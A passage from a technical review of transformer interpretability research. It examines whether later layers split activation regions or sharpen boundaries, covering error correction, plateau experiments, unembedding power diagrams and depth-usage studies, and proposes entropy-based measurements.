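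The next layer then takes 0.1 as its input. Over many layers, such errors can grow exponentially. An error of 0.01 that doubled at each layer would reach 0.64 after six layers, and a false reading would be hard to tell from a true one. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It takes in the features with some interference and outputs the same features with much less. The network then needs two layers for each layer of the logical circuit it imitates. If the circuit keeps few features active, a network of width d can imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5. For d = 4,096, d^1.5 is about 262,000, though the theorem ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

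To correct errors, a layer has to move readings near 0 closer to 0 and readings near 1 closer to 1. The two-attractor map g does this, and a stack of such layers produces plateaus separated by a boundary that gets steeper with each layer. If transformers correct interference in this way, each plateau surrounds a valid combination of features, and an altered activation stays on its plateau until some reading crosses the threshold. Correction alone would then sharpen existing boundaries without adding new ones.

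The theory covers fully connected ReLU networks with features that are either present or absent, but real features may come in degrees, and many may be present at once. Hänni and colleagues themselves describe the plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 as only weak evidence for error correction.

### An explanation without interference

Plateaus could also arise in a network that has no interference to correct. Many texts differ in ways that barely affect what comes next. For example, replacing the worked examples that precede a question in a prompt changes the activation at the end of the question, but a model that answers correctly either way must make nearly the same prediction. An accurate model should therefore respond weakly to small changes around activations from real text, but training does not similarly constrain its response to random vectors.

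This rival explanation also accounts for some differences between directions. If later layers read features along particular directions, a random change hardly affects any one reading, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to the direction being read. A random step of length 10 in 768 dimensions typically changes a given reading by only about 0.36, while a step of the same length along the direction being read changes it by 10.

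Both explanations predict that plateaus appear during training, and that they appear around real activations but not random ones, so most of the evidence from GPT-2 and OLMo doesn't help to choose between them.

The rival explanation gives a reason for plateaus but doesn't explain how the layers produce them. If the layers only read activations linearly, the response to a random step would be small and grow steadily, without a flat start and a sudden jump. Some nonlinear process must therefore suppress small changes relative to large ones. One could also call that process error correction, but the "errors" would be irrelevant differences between texts rather than interference between features.

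### Feature directions against mixtures

If layers correct interference, they should respond differently to a large change in one feature than to small changes in several. Suppose each feature has a threshold of 0.5. A step of length 0.6 along one feature crosses its threshold, but a step of the same length split equally between two features at right angles changes each by only 0.42 and crosses neither threshold.

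Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by rotating activations towards mixtures of two directions. To get candidates for real features, they averaged the differences between activations on matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". This gave 33 directions for concepts such as gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. From these they formed 318 pairs with little overlap. For each pair, they tried many mixtures and recorded how far they could rotate an activation before the output changed by a fixed amount.

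They model the response to a change v as

R(v) = F(w₁|f₁·v|^p + w₂|f₂·v|^p + …)

where the f's are the feature directions, the w's are their sensitivities and F is a function of one variable. The exponent p determines how mixtures compare with pure directions. If two directions at right angles are equally sensitive, an equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a pure change to have the same effect. That factor is 1 for p = 2, about 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3. It approaches 1.41 as p grows, which is the case of fully independent thresholds. On a plot of the two components, the edge of the plateau is an ellipse for p = 2 and bulges towards a rectangle as p rises.

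With p = 2, the model can't respond more strongly to every feature direction than to the mixtures. The sum inside F then equals vᵀAv, where A is a d × d matrix, so it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. In the example with 32 features in 16 dimensions and equal sensitivities, the sum is exactly 2 for every v of length 1, so the model responds equally to all directions. With p = 4, the sum is 1.06 for each of the 32 features but 0.63 for an equal mixture of two axis features. With unequal sensitivities, p = 2 still fails because some mixtures of the most sensitive features have a larger effect than the least sensitive feature.

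In Gemma-2-9B, the fitted exponents were as follows:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO directions | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
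| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers, without using labelled examples. The first three rows are candidate features and the last three are controls. The differences between random prompts are the strictest control because they are also averages of differences between real activations, but without a shared concept. Their exponent is near 2, so the higher exponents don't come just from the general shape of the activation data.

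The result for matched prompts held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Aya families. It also held for other patching and readout layers, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63 across all the variations. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the directions towards random ones, the exponent p fell from about 2.4 to 2. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps with the strictest control.

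The effect is consistent but small. An exponent of 2.3 means an equal mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent may be higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. They checked this in two-layer toy networks that remove noise from their input and have 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as their 1,024 hidden units. Along the true features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest in the network with the most features. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, about the same as in the language models.

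The toy network shows that the method can detect error correction and that inaccurate directions lower p. It doesn't show that a network would learn error correction, because this one suppresses small inputs by design. Its units apply the cube of tanh, which is almost flat around zero.

These exponents are evidence against the simplest form of the rival explanation, in which later layers respond linearly to changes along feature directions. The squared distance in the output would then have the form vᵀAv, and p would be 2. But a network could have thresholds for individual features without having more features than dimensions. The experiment used only 33 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so it can't show that the model has too many features to keep at right angles. It supports the claim that the model treats features specially much more directly than the claim that it corrects interference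 between them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also allow that plateaus may reflect a general robustness the model learns. Alternatively, real activations may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions, and later layers may move nearby activations back onto it. In that case, correction wouldn't depend on fixed feature directions. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with a high exponent p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high p is not enough to identify a feature.

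### Barriers between natural activations

Another way to look for error correction is to compare natural activations with synthetic ones that have similar statistics. Finlayson and colleagues did this with the circular paths described in the previous section and found that a high-speed barrier separated natural activations but generally not synthetic ones. Both kinds were in low-speed stretches, which the layers compress compared with the rest of the circle, so compression around a point doesn't by itself show that the point is natural.

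For a single layer, the speed profiles of natural and synthetic activations did not differ significantly. This is consistent with many layers each contributing a little to the barrier. The result doesn't isolate the effect of using several layers, though, because the measurements that showed barriers also used pairs of activations.

They also used the method to look at languages in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer-16 activations for Wikipedia texts in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as directions from one language to another. They then mapped how layers 16 to 19 expand a sphere that passes through a real activation and extends in the English-to-Chinese and English-to-Greek directions. All six maps, two for each language, had three low-expansion areas separated by higher-expansion barriers. Each activation was in its own language's area. English,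 the main language of the training data, had the largest area.

These areas also matched the model's predictions. When Finlayson and colleagues moved an activation from the English area to the Chinese one, the top prediction changed from English to Chinese tokens. Steering with one fixed strength can stop short of the Chinese area or overshoot it. They therefore chose a strength for each activation that placed it at the point of lowest speed in the target area, and compared this with fixed strengths on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text:

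| Strength of steering | Chinese top prediction: Wikipedia | Web text | Non-Chinese top prediction: Wikipedia | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each activation | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining predictions were tokens, such as punctuation, that don't clearly belong to one language. The adaptive method was significantly better than the tuned one on both sets. Finlayson and colleagues report a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens, which corresponds to the fall from 8.2% to 6.6% on web text. On Wikipedia, where the fixed strength had been tuned, the gain was about one percentage point or less.

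The steering result shows that a boundary's location contains useful information about behaviour. But an accurate model would need to make different predictions for English and Chinese text whether or not its features interfered. Both explanations are therefore compatible with the barriers, and with their absence between synthetic activations, because training doesn't require a model to keep those apart.

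### Do altered activations recover?

If later layers correct errors, they should also reduce a displacement that a researcher adds to an activation. Several experiments have found some recovery, but the result depends on the measurement.

The displacement experiments in *Transformer Dynamics* moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B to points on a grid in the plane of the two main directions of variation. Activations displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered fairly well, but those displaced at layer 0 often ended up far from their usual path. Recovery was even worse at layer 31, which is unsurprising because it is the last layer and almost no computation remains. The experiments used one test sentence, and the researchers warn that such large jumps may not represent the response to subtler changes.

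*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a steering vector and compared the altered residual stream with the original at each later layer. The cosine similarity between the two returned towards 1, and the component along the added vector decayed exponentially. Cosine similarity can rise without any correction. If the original stream has length 10 and the change has length 5 at right angles to it, the similarity is 0.89. If later layers lengthen the original stream to 40 and the change stays at 5, the similarity rises to 0.99. The decay along the added vector is better evidence of correction, but later layers may have rotated the change into other directions instead of removing it.

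In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), displaced activations never rejoined their original path. At the output, they were 1.1 to 3.1 times as far from it as just after the displacement. But the stream itself grew by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7 over the same layers, so the displacements became smaller relative to it, especially when many layers followed. Measured this way, 26% to 53% of a displacement at layer 8 remained at the output, compared with 79% to 102% of one at layer 20.

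One component that the researchers erased returned almost completely. They call it "regenerated" rather than an "attractor" because the rest of the activation stayed displaced. Later layers may simply write such a component again, and attention can help because earlier positions still contain the unaltered text.

Regeneration may also explain a result in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), which rotated a small component close to the model's prediction almost completely away from its original direction. By the second-to-last layer, the component was back within 0.2 to 1.7 degrees of that direction in seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Recovery was weaker in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. One of them was still off by up to about 30 degrees on a more diverse set of prompts.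 The angle can recover even if the altered part remains, provided later layers add a large amount in the original direction.

Error correction can be tested with synthetic activations, which have no original path to return to. Finlayson and colleagues inserted them at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and measured each activation's growth rate, the ratio of its length after a layer to its length before. Natural activations typically grow moderately at each layer, while synthetic ones with similar statistics often shrink. After more layers, the growth rates of the synthetic activations approached those of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gradually moves the synthetic activations to more natural regions.

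An activation shrinks only if the layer's output points partly against it, which rarely happens by chance in thousands of dimensions. But two activations can grow at the same rate and still be far apart. The synthetic vector also becomes a smaller part of the total as each layer adds its output. The drift is therefore consistent with correction, but it doesn't show that each activation ends up near a natural one.

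### Layers that partly undo the previous layer

A layer can shrink a change only if its response points partly against that change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found similar opposition in ordinary text, without displacing any activations. The paper compared the vector each layer adds to the residual stream with the vector the next layer adds. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. If the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.

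The opposition depends directly on the previous layer. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced the contribution, the opposition weakened. The relationship was close to linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the same direction, which partly replaced what was missing.

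To see which parts of the previous layer's contribution a layer opposes, they averaged the layer's Jacobian with its transpose and looked at the eigenvalues for the fifty directions in which that contribution was strongest. These directions accounted for a little over 15% of the contribution's variance. Many eigenvalues were near −1, which they read as complete cancellation, and another group was near 0.5, which they read as reinforcement. For pairs of layers without the opposition, the eigenvalues were mostly near 0. So the next layer seems to remove some parts of the contribution and strengthen others, instead of reducing all of it equally.

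An eigenvalue of −1 in this averaged matrix means only that the layer removes the component along a change's original direction, so the change may not disappear. For example, a layer that rotated every vector in a plane by 90 degrees would have two eigenvalues of −1 but leave all lengths the same. To show that small changes shrink, one would have to measure the length of v + Jv and compare it with the length of v.

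Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In the number "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202", and the next layer would keep the right one. They didn't test this directly, but the opposition was more common on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, and it increased with the amount of preceding text. If the hypothesis is right, the layers correct misinterpretations of tokens, which could occur even if no two features interfered with each other.

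The opposition between neighbouring layers is also absent from GPT-2, the model family with the clearest evidence of layer-by-layer sharpening. Such opposition therefore can't be necessary for sharpening, though it may contribute in other models.

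## Do later layers add new distinctions, or refine and merge old ones?

Patching experiments start from an activation inside the network and follow its effect forwards. We can also work backwards from the output, because the weights in a language model's last step determine exactly how that step divides the space of final activations.

### One cell for each token

The unembedding gives token j the score W_j·z + b_j, where z is the vector that enters it, W_j is the token's vector and b_j is its bias. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, show that the sets on which each token has the highest score form a power diagram, the structure that Balestriero and colleagues found in ReLU layers. The cell of token j has the centre c_j and the offset ν_j (Ma and Wolfinger call it a weight):

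c_j = W_j / 2

ν_j = b_j + ‖W_j‖² / 4

The vector z belongs to the token with the smallest value of ‖z − c_j‖² − ν_j. By the same algebra as for ReLU layers, this is the token with the highest score.

Most current models have no biases in the unembedding, but the offsets still differ because some token vectors are longer than others. Suppose token A has the vector (4, 0) and token B has (1, 1). At the activation (1, 1), which equals B's vector, A scores 4 and B scores only 2. Without biases, multiplying z by any positive number multiplies every score by the same number, so the highest-scoring token stays the same and each cell is a cone with its tip at the origin.

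Each cell is convex and therefore in one piece, so there are at most as many cells as tokens, about 50,000 in GPT-2. There can be fewer, because if a token's vector is the average of two others, its score is always the average of theirs and never higher than both.

### Cutting backwards, merging forwards

These limits don't apply at earlier layers. Ma and Wolfinger find the decision regions there by labeling each activation with the top token that the remaining layers produce from it. Each region therefore contains all the activations that end up in the same final cell, and it may consist of many separate pieces even though the final cell is a single piece.

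Their example is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 12 units, trained to sort points in a plane into three classes. Twelve lines, one per unit, cut the plane into at most 79 linear regions. The boundaries between classes cut some of these regions again, and each resulting piece gets one of only three labels.

The tent map shows how the pieces multiply. Let the output have two cells, one above 1/2 and one below, and count the pieces of each cell at a point in the stack with a given number of layers still to run:

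| Layers still to run | Pieces that end above 1/2 | Pieces that end below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

This network subdivides its regions if we read the table backwards from the output, layer by layer, and merges them if we read it forwards. For example, with two layers left to run, 0.2 and 0.8 lie in different regions, both of which the remaining layers send above 1/2. The next layer maps both numbers to 0.4, so they are in the same region from then on.

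This holds for any continuous layer with a fixed context. The layer maps each connected piece into a single connected piece at the next layer, so it can't split a piece, though it can map two pieces into the same one.

This follows from how the labels work and doesn't prove that layers only merge. Each label already takes all the later layers into account, so a later layer can't add a new one. Splitting, as defined in the first section, is measured by comparing successive readout layers while the patching layer stays fixed. Suppose two activations at layer 5 lead to different tokens, but their effects stay nearly identical until layer 30 separates them. The pulled-back map at layer 5 already has a boundary between them. The map shows where the final boundaries lie, but not which layer made them steep.

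### Attention moves activations between regions

Ma and Wolfinger first consider a model that reads a single token. Each attention head gives its only position a weight of 1, so the attention block is a fixed linear map. If the MLP blocks use ReLUs and there is no layer normalisation, the whole model is piecewise linear. Ma and Wolfinger describe the regions that lead to one output cell as a tree rooted at that cell. The branches join on the way to the output, like the pieces in the table. The trees are static because they depend only on the model's weights.

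A longer prompt changes what attention adds. At each layer, Ma and Wolfinger calculate the displacement

Δ = (what attention adds in this prompt) − (what it would add for the token alone)

This displacement can move the activation into another tree's region. The activation then follows the same static map until attention moves it again. In "The capital of France is", for example, the activation at "is" ends up in the tree for "Paris", which it would not reach if "is" appeared alone. In late layers, the displacement may no longer move the activation to a different tree. Ma and Wolfinger take this as a sign that the model is converging on its answer.

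This movement isn't splitting, though the two are easy to confuse. In the prompt about France and in "The capital of Italy is", the activations at "is" start out identical, because the token and its position are the same, and end in the cells for "Paris" and "Rome". They separate because the earlier tokens differ, not because a layer has divided a region. Splitting concerns two activations in the same context.

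Attention could also cause real splitting, because two nearby activations in one context might attend to different earlier tokens and so receive very different displacements. But holding the output of attention constant in GPT-2 Large hardly changed the plateaus, so attention doesn't seem to have caused splitting on the paths that Shinkle and Heimersheim tested.

The static trees also map activation space differently than patching does. Ma and Wolfinger decode an activation by running it through the remaining layers while letting its position attend only to itself, a method they call the Geometric Lens. Patching leaves attention to the other tokens in place, so an activation in the tree for "Paris" can still make the model answer "Lyon".

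### How well do the tests support this picture?

The trees are exact only for a simplified model. Real language models mostly use smooth activation functions, so Ma and Wolfinger replace each one with a ReLU network that matches it within a tolerance ε on a dataset. A close enough match preserves the model's top predictions on that data, but the number of linear regions depends on ε, because approximating a curve four times as accurately takes about twice as many straight segments. Ma and Wolfinger also argue that normalisation does not change which region each activation is assigned to, but it divides each vector by its own length, so the blocks after it are no longer affine on those regions.

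One theorem in the preprint is also wrong as stated. It gives a condition under which one token's cell contains another's, but the cells of a power diagram don't overlap. For example, two tokens with the vectors 4 and 1 on a line and no biases meet the condition, but the first token's cell is where z is positive and the second's is where z is negative. Ma and Wolfinger use the corresponding score to recover hierarchies, such as "animal" above "dog". The score isn't evidence that one region lies inside another, but it may still indicate which of two concepts is broader, and it beat a random baseline on most of the word lists they tried.

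The experiments test how well the method reads activations. In one, the prompt describes a fictional world where two French cities have swapped names, then asks where the Louvre is. Models usually answer with one of the two swapped cities. On three sets of such prompts, Phi-2's normal answer was correct at most 1% of the time, while the Geometric Lens at layer 20 gave the correct city 31% to 56% of the time. Two older decoding methods also recovered some correct answers, though usually fewer.

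With the simpler prompt about the capital of France, the lens's top token in layers 20 to 25 was "Paris" without the space that normally comes before a word. In the last layers, the version with the space replaced it. This suggests that late layers settle a fine distinction between two forms of the same answer. But this example follows only one activation through the network, and a test for splitting would have to follow two that start close together. None of the experiments did that or counted regions.

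### How sharp are the boundaries between tokens?

Crossing from one token's cell into another's need not change the output abruptly. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measures how fast the prediction changes around a final activation with the matrix

G = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

where the rows of W are the token vectors and p holds the predicted probabilities. If only two tokens have any chance, the sensitivity to a small step v is

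p₁p₂ ((w₁ − w₂)·v)²

The factor p₁p₂ is 0.25 when the two tokens are tied, 0.09 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and about 0.01 when they are 99% and 1%. The final softmax therefore makes the prediction most sensitive at the boundary, even if earlier layers add nothing to this effect.

The width of this zone depends on the token vectors. To raise a token's probability from 10% to 90%, the difference between the two scores has to change by about 4.4, so the activation has to move at least 4.4/‖w₁ − w₂‖. The unembedding is the same for every input, so earlier layers can only make this transition more abrupt by moving activations across the zone faster.

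Mabrok also defines an "expressibility gap", the share of the space of meaningful activations in which the model doesn't confidently favor any one token. The theory treats these activations as a smooth surface, which Mabrok estimates has only about 1% to 3% as many dimensions as the space around it. The theory predicts that the gap grows in proportion to the confidence threshold. In six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, a straight line fitted the results closely (R² was above 0.985).

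The gap's steady growth suggests that there is no empty strip between the activations and the boundaries between tokens. If there were, the gap would stay near zero for small thresholds and grow only later. Activations near a boundary make sense for language, since "door" and "window" could be almost equally likely after "She opened the". Token cells are therefore a poor substitute for stable regions, whose plateaus surround real activations. The straight-line growth is also weak evidence for the theory behind it, because almost any smooth spread of activations across the boundaries would produce a straight line.

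### The second half of the network mostly refines a prediction

Research on how models use their depth is also relevant here, because later layers seem less likely to create new regions if they mainly repeat or adjust what earlier layers did.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared 132 base models from a public leaderboard. Deeper models tended to score higher, and the number of layers helped predict scores even after accounting for other measures of scale. They then examined what the layers contribute in several models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

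They compared the length of the vector each layer adds with the length of the residual stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Over much of the first half, the added vectors pointed partly against the stream, which suggests the layers were removing information. From about the point where the ratio fell, the vectors pointed partly along the stream, as if the layers were strengthening what was already there.

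A layer can strengthen what is already in the residual stream without sharpening a boundary. If it adds a vector exactly parallel to the stream, the stream only gets longer, and the normalisation before the unembedding removes the extra length, so the prediction stays the same. To sharpen a boundary, a layer has to add different vectors to activations on either side of it.

Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the contributions of the layers after it. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed them a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though it affected the final prediction about as much. The second-half layers seem to matter for the final prediction, but mostly without building on one another.

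In a further test, they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. A distinction that first appears in the second half would therefore matter mainly for the next token and little for the text after it. When they applied the unembedding directly to the residual stream, the resulting predictions began to approach the model's final ones around the middle of the model. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

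If models built up their answers step by step, they should use later layers more for harder questions. Csordás and colleagues tested this on questions that chain several facts together and on competition maths problems of different difficulty, with 20 examples per level. The average position of the layers that most influenced later tokens didn't rise with the number of facts or with the difficulty.

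### Deeper models stretch the same computation

A deeper model could use its additional layers for something new, or it could do the same work in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. Any new computation in the larger model should be hard to predict from the smaller one. They found that layers at the same relative depth, such as a third of the way up each model, matched best, and they describe the larger model as a "stretched out" version of the smaller one.

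This fits the idea that more layers sharpen the same boundaries more gradually. But a linear map can be accurate overall and still miss a fine distinction. Suppose the larger model separates two meanings that the smaller one does not, and this difference makes up 1% of an activation's squared length. The error from missing it completely is only 10% of the activation's length.

Artificial languages allow a cleaner test because researchers know which steps a model must carry out. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated sentences from a hierarchy of hidden symbols. Each symbol expands into two others, so four rounds produce 16 visible tokens. The standard method for optimal prediction works up the hierarchy from the visible tokens and then back down to the next one, which takes 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 steps. Pairs of languages shared the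 upper rules but had different lower ones, so a sentence and its translation had the same upper symbols.

Doshi and colleagues trained transformers on these languages and measured how similarly each layer represented translated sentences. Similarity was low in the first layers, highest in the middle and low again near the output. When they varied the number of layers, the same pattern spread across the available depth. This works only above a minimum depth, below which predictions get worse. The minimum isn't always seven, because a hierarchy with a fixed shape also permits a five-step shortcut.

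The same languages show how a layer can merge distinctions without erasing them. Each hidden symbol can expand into any of four pairs, so at any level 64 pairs correspond to 16 parents. A layer that identifies the parent treats its four pairs as equivalent. But the residual stream keeps the original pairs, because the model still needs them when it works back down the hierarchy.

Doshi and colleagues isolated the new information in each layer's activations by subtracting the part that a linear map could predict from the previous layer. In the first half of the network, the remainder was more similar between translations than the full activations were. They found the same across most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences with their Romanian or Polish translations. A patching experiment that measures distances between full activations could miss this kind of merging.

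Near the output, the activations for a sentence and its translation become less similar again, which fits the separate language areas that Finlayson and colleagues mapped in Llama. A sentence and its translation are different contexts, so this is not splitting in the strict sense.

### Similar layers can average out their errors

Additional layers that make similar estimates can still improve predictions, because their separate errors partly cancel. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, call this ensemble averaging and distinguish it from two other ways of using depth. In compositional assembly, layers build abstract features out of simpler ones. In procedural assembly, they follow a smooth path in ever smaller steps.

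Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer of Pythia-410m turns an activation. The first and last layers each turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and most layers in between by roughly 26. About 99.6% of tokens followed this pattern. For the other 0.4%, the activations stopped changing early. The tokens they checked from this group were the first in their documents, so simpler inputs didn't generally finish sooner, although compositional assembly suggests they would. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers made smaller turns, with angles roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. The directions of successive updates were only weakly related, which fits averaging better than a smooth path.

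The loss, a measure of prediction error, provides similar evidence. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models with separate terms for width, depth and amount of training data. The depth term fell as 1/ℓ^(1.2 ± 0.3), where ℓ is the number of layers. With an exponent of 1, doubling the layers would halve this part of the loss. The fit has seven free parameters, so it supports an inverse relationship but doesn't establish its cause.

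Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, derive such a relationship for a simplified transformer. It has to find the two items in its context that best match a query and average their labels. With L layers, the error is

C + (A − C)/L

where A is the average error of a single layer and C is the part that the layers share. If A is 0.10 and C is 0.02, the error is 0.10 with one layer, 0.04 with four and 0.025 with 16. When the model had to copy only the single best match, one layer was enough and more didn't help. The layers in this model all read the same fixed context, so averaging is part of its design. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs when they relaxed some of the simplifications.

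Averaging similar layers reduces error only if their outputs differ somewhat. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the squared error of the combined output as the layers' average squared error minus their diversity, which is how far their outputs spread around the mean. For example, if two layers estimate 3 and 7 when the answer is 5, their average squared error and diversity are both 4, so their mean has no error. If both estimate 7, they have no diversity and the error stays at 4. The paper concludes that added layers help only when they behave differently from the others, and that the gains tend to shrink as layers accumulate.

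Several layers of ReLU units that read the same input in parallel amount to one wide layer. They can't fold each other's outputs, so they don't multiply regions as stacked layers can.

They also can't sharpen a boundary indefinitely. For example, suppose an activation moves steadily from 0 to 1 along a path, and each layer adds the same step, 0.1 high and spread over the middle tenth of the path. The steepest slope, divided by the total change along the path, is 1 without any layers, 5.5 after ten and 8.2 after 40, but it never exceeds 10. If each layer acted on the previous layer's output, as in the two-attractor map, the slope could keep growing.

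Averaging over layers can also correct a boundary's position without changing its steepness much. If each layer puts its step in a slightly wrong place, the average of many layers is centred closer to the right place. This refines the prediction, but it neither splits a region nor sharpens the boundary.

### The case for splitting

Averaging can't replace a computation in which one step needs the result of another. The minimum depth in the artificial languages is one example, and Csordás and colleagues found another when they trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on generated maths questions. In the four examples they examined, later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers, and when the models weren't trained to predict the questions. Pretrained models may therefore fail to use more depth on harder problems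 because of their design and training, not because transformers in general can't.

A computation with dependent steps can split regions. Suppose an activation records 100 yes-or-no facts, each as a coordinate of 1 or −1. Two activations that differ in one fact are 2 apart, while two random ones are about 14 apart. If the tolerance is 20% of that typical distance, the first two lie in the same region. If a later layer then calculates whether the number of true facts is odd or even, and the output depends mainly on the answer, changing any single fact changes the output greatly. The layer has therefore added many boundaries within what used to be one region.

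Real tasks are rarely this extreme, but a single detail often decides an answer. A "not" early in a legal clause may change the activations little in the first layers but reverse the conclusion in the last ones. Attention carries this detail to the last position, so a patching experiment would have to start from a layer where the activation at that position already contains it.

More capable models also make finer distinctions. Doshi and colleagues' models learned the rules of the hierarchy one level at a time as training data increased, from the visible tokens upwards. Their test loss fell in steps, with plateaus where the theory predicted them. A model can use the symbols at a given level to predict the next token only after it has learned the rules there. Contexts that it used to treat alike can then lead to different predictions. Larger language models may similarly separate prompts that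 smaller ones group together, as Janiak and colleagues' Qwen2 results hinted.

These comparisons are between different models or stages of training. A better model could have more boundaries from its first layers onwards, with later layers only sharpening them. The minimum depth is stronger evidence because it concerns what successive layers do within one network. But even a computation that needs many layers can be mostly merging, as when a model reduces 64 pairs of symbols to 16 parents.

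### Large updates can leave regions unchanged

Measurements of what a layer adds are only indirect evidence about regions, because regions depend on how the layer moves neighbouring activations relative to each other. A layer that added the same long vector to every activation would make a large contribution but leave the distances between them unchanged. Another layer might create a boundary with a small contribution, by adding 0.5 to one coordinate on one side of a threshold and subtracting 0.5 on the other. Llama's later layers could therefore still be splitting regions, even though their contributions are small.

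Skipping a layer has a similar limitation. If the prediction gets worse, the layer may have created a boundary, steepened one or moved the activation to the correct side of an existing one. The loss is even less specific, because it averages over all tokens. A new boundary that affects one token in 10,000 would hardly change the loss, even if that token determined the answer to a question.

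## How could splitting and sharpening be measured separately, layer by layer?

A direct test has to follow neighbouring activations through the layers and measure how steep the boundaries are separately from how many regions there are. The method proposed below is not established, but it is built from existing tools.

### Three quantities for each readout layer

Fix a patching layer l and a context. For each later readout layer m, record:

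- the maximum slope of the relative change D_m along a path between two activations
- the number of peaks in speed along the same path that rise above a cut-off
- the grouping P(m), which sorts many activations by how close together their outputs at layer m are

The speed is how far the output moves from one point on the path to the next, divided by the average for the whole path. If the output changes steadily, the speed is 1 throughout. On the staircase from the first section, the speed is about 15 on the steeper riser and 10 on the other, so two peaks exceed a cut-off of 5.

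The maximum slope can mislead if we don't also count the peaks. Suppose a single boundary takes up a tenth of the path and accounts for all the change, so the maximum slope is 10. The next layer leaves this boundary unchanged and adds a second one of the same height and width, in the same direction. The total change doubles, so the maximum slope falls to 5, even though neither boundary is less steep than the original. The number of peaks rises from one to two, which correctly indicates a split.

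A path shows only the boundaries it crosses, so we compute P(m) from many activations, perhaps 1,000. We insert each one into the same context after layer l and record the output of every later layer. The sample should include activations that start close together, such as those for the same word in different sentences. The experiments on GPT-2 Large left these out.

The simplest context contains only a beginning-of-text marker, as in some of Finlayson and colleagues' experiments. They kept the marker because some models, particularly Llama, behave strangely without it. This context isolates the effect of the MLP blocks. Splits that depend on attention to earlier words can appear only in a longer context, so the test should use several contexts and keep their groupings separate.

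Grouping by output counts two separate regions as one group if they lead to the same output, as 0.2 and 0.8 do under the tent map. A peak in speed between two members of a group suggests that they may lie in separate regions, though another path might connect them without crossing a boundary.

### Comparing groupings by conditional entropy

Let P and Q be two groupings of the same n activations. Write n_p for the number in group p of P, and n_pq for the number that are in both group p of P and group q of Q. The conditional entropy of Q given P is

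H(Q | P) = − Σ_p (n_p / n) Σ_q (n_pq / n_p) log₂(n_pq / n_p)

where terms with n_pq = 0 count as zero. This is the average number of bits we still need to identify an activation's group in Q if we already know its group in P. It is zero exactly when every group of P lies entirely inside one group of Q.

Comparing successive layers in both directions separates the possibilities:

| H(P(m+1) given P(m)) | H(P(m) given P(m+1)) | Interpretation |
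|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Near zero | Splitting |
| Near zero | Above zero | Merging |
| Above zero | Above zero | Both, or activations moving between groups |
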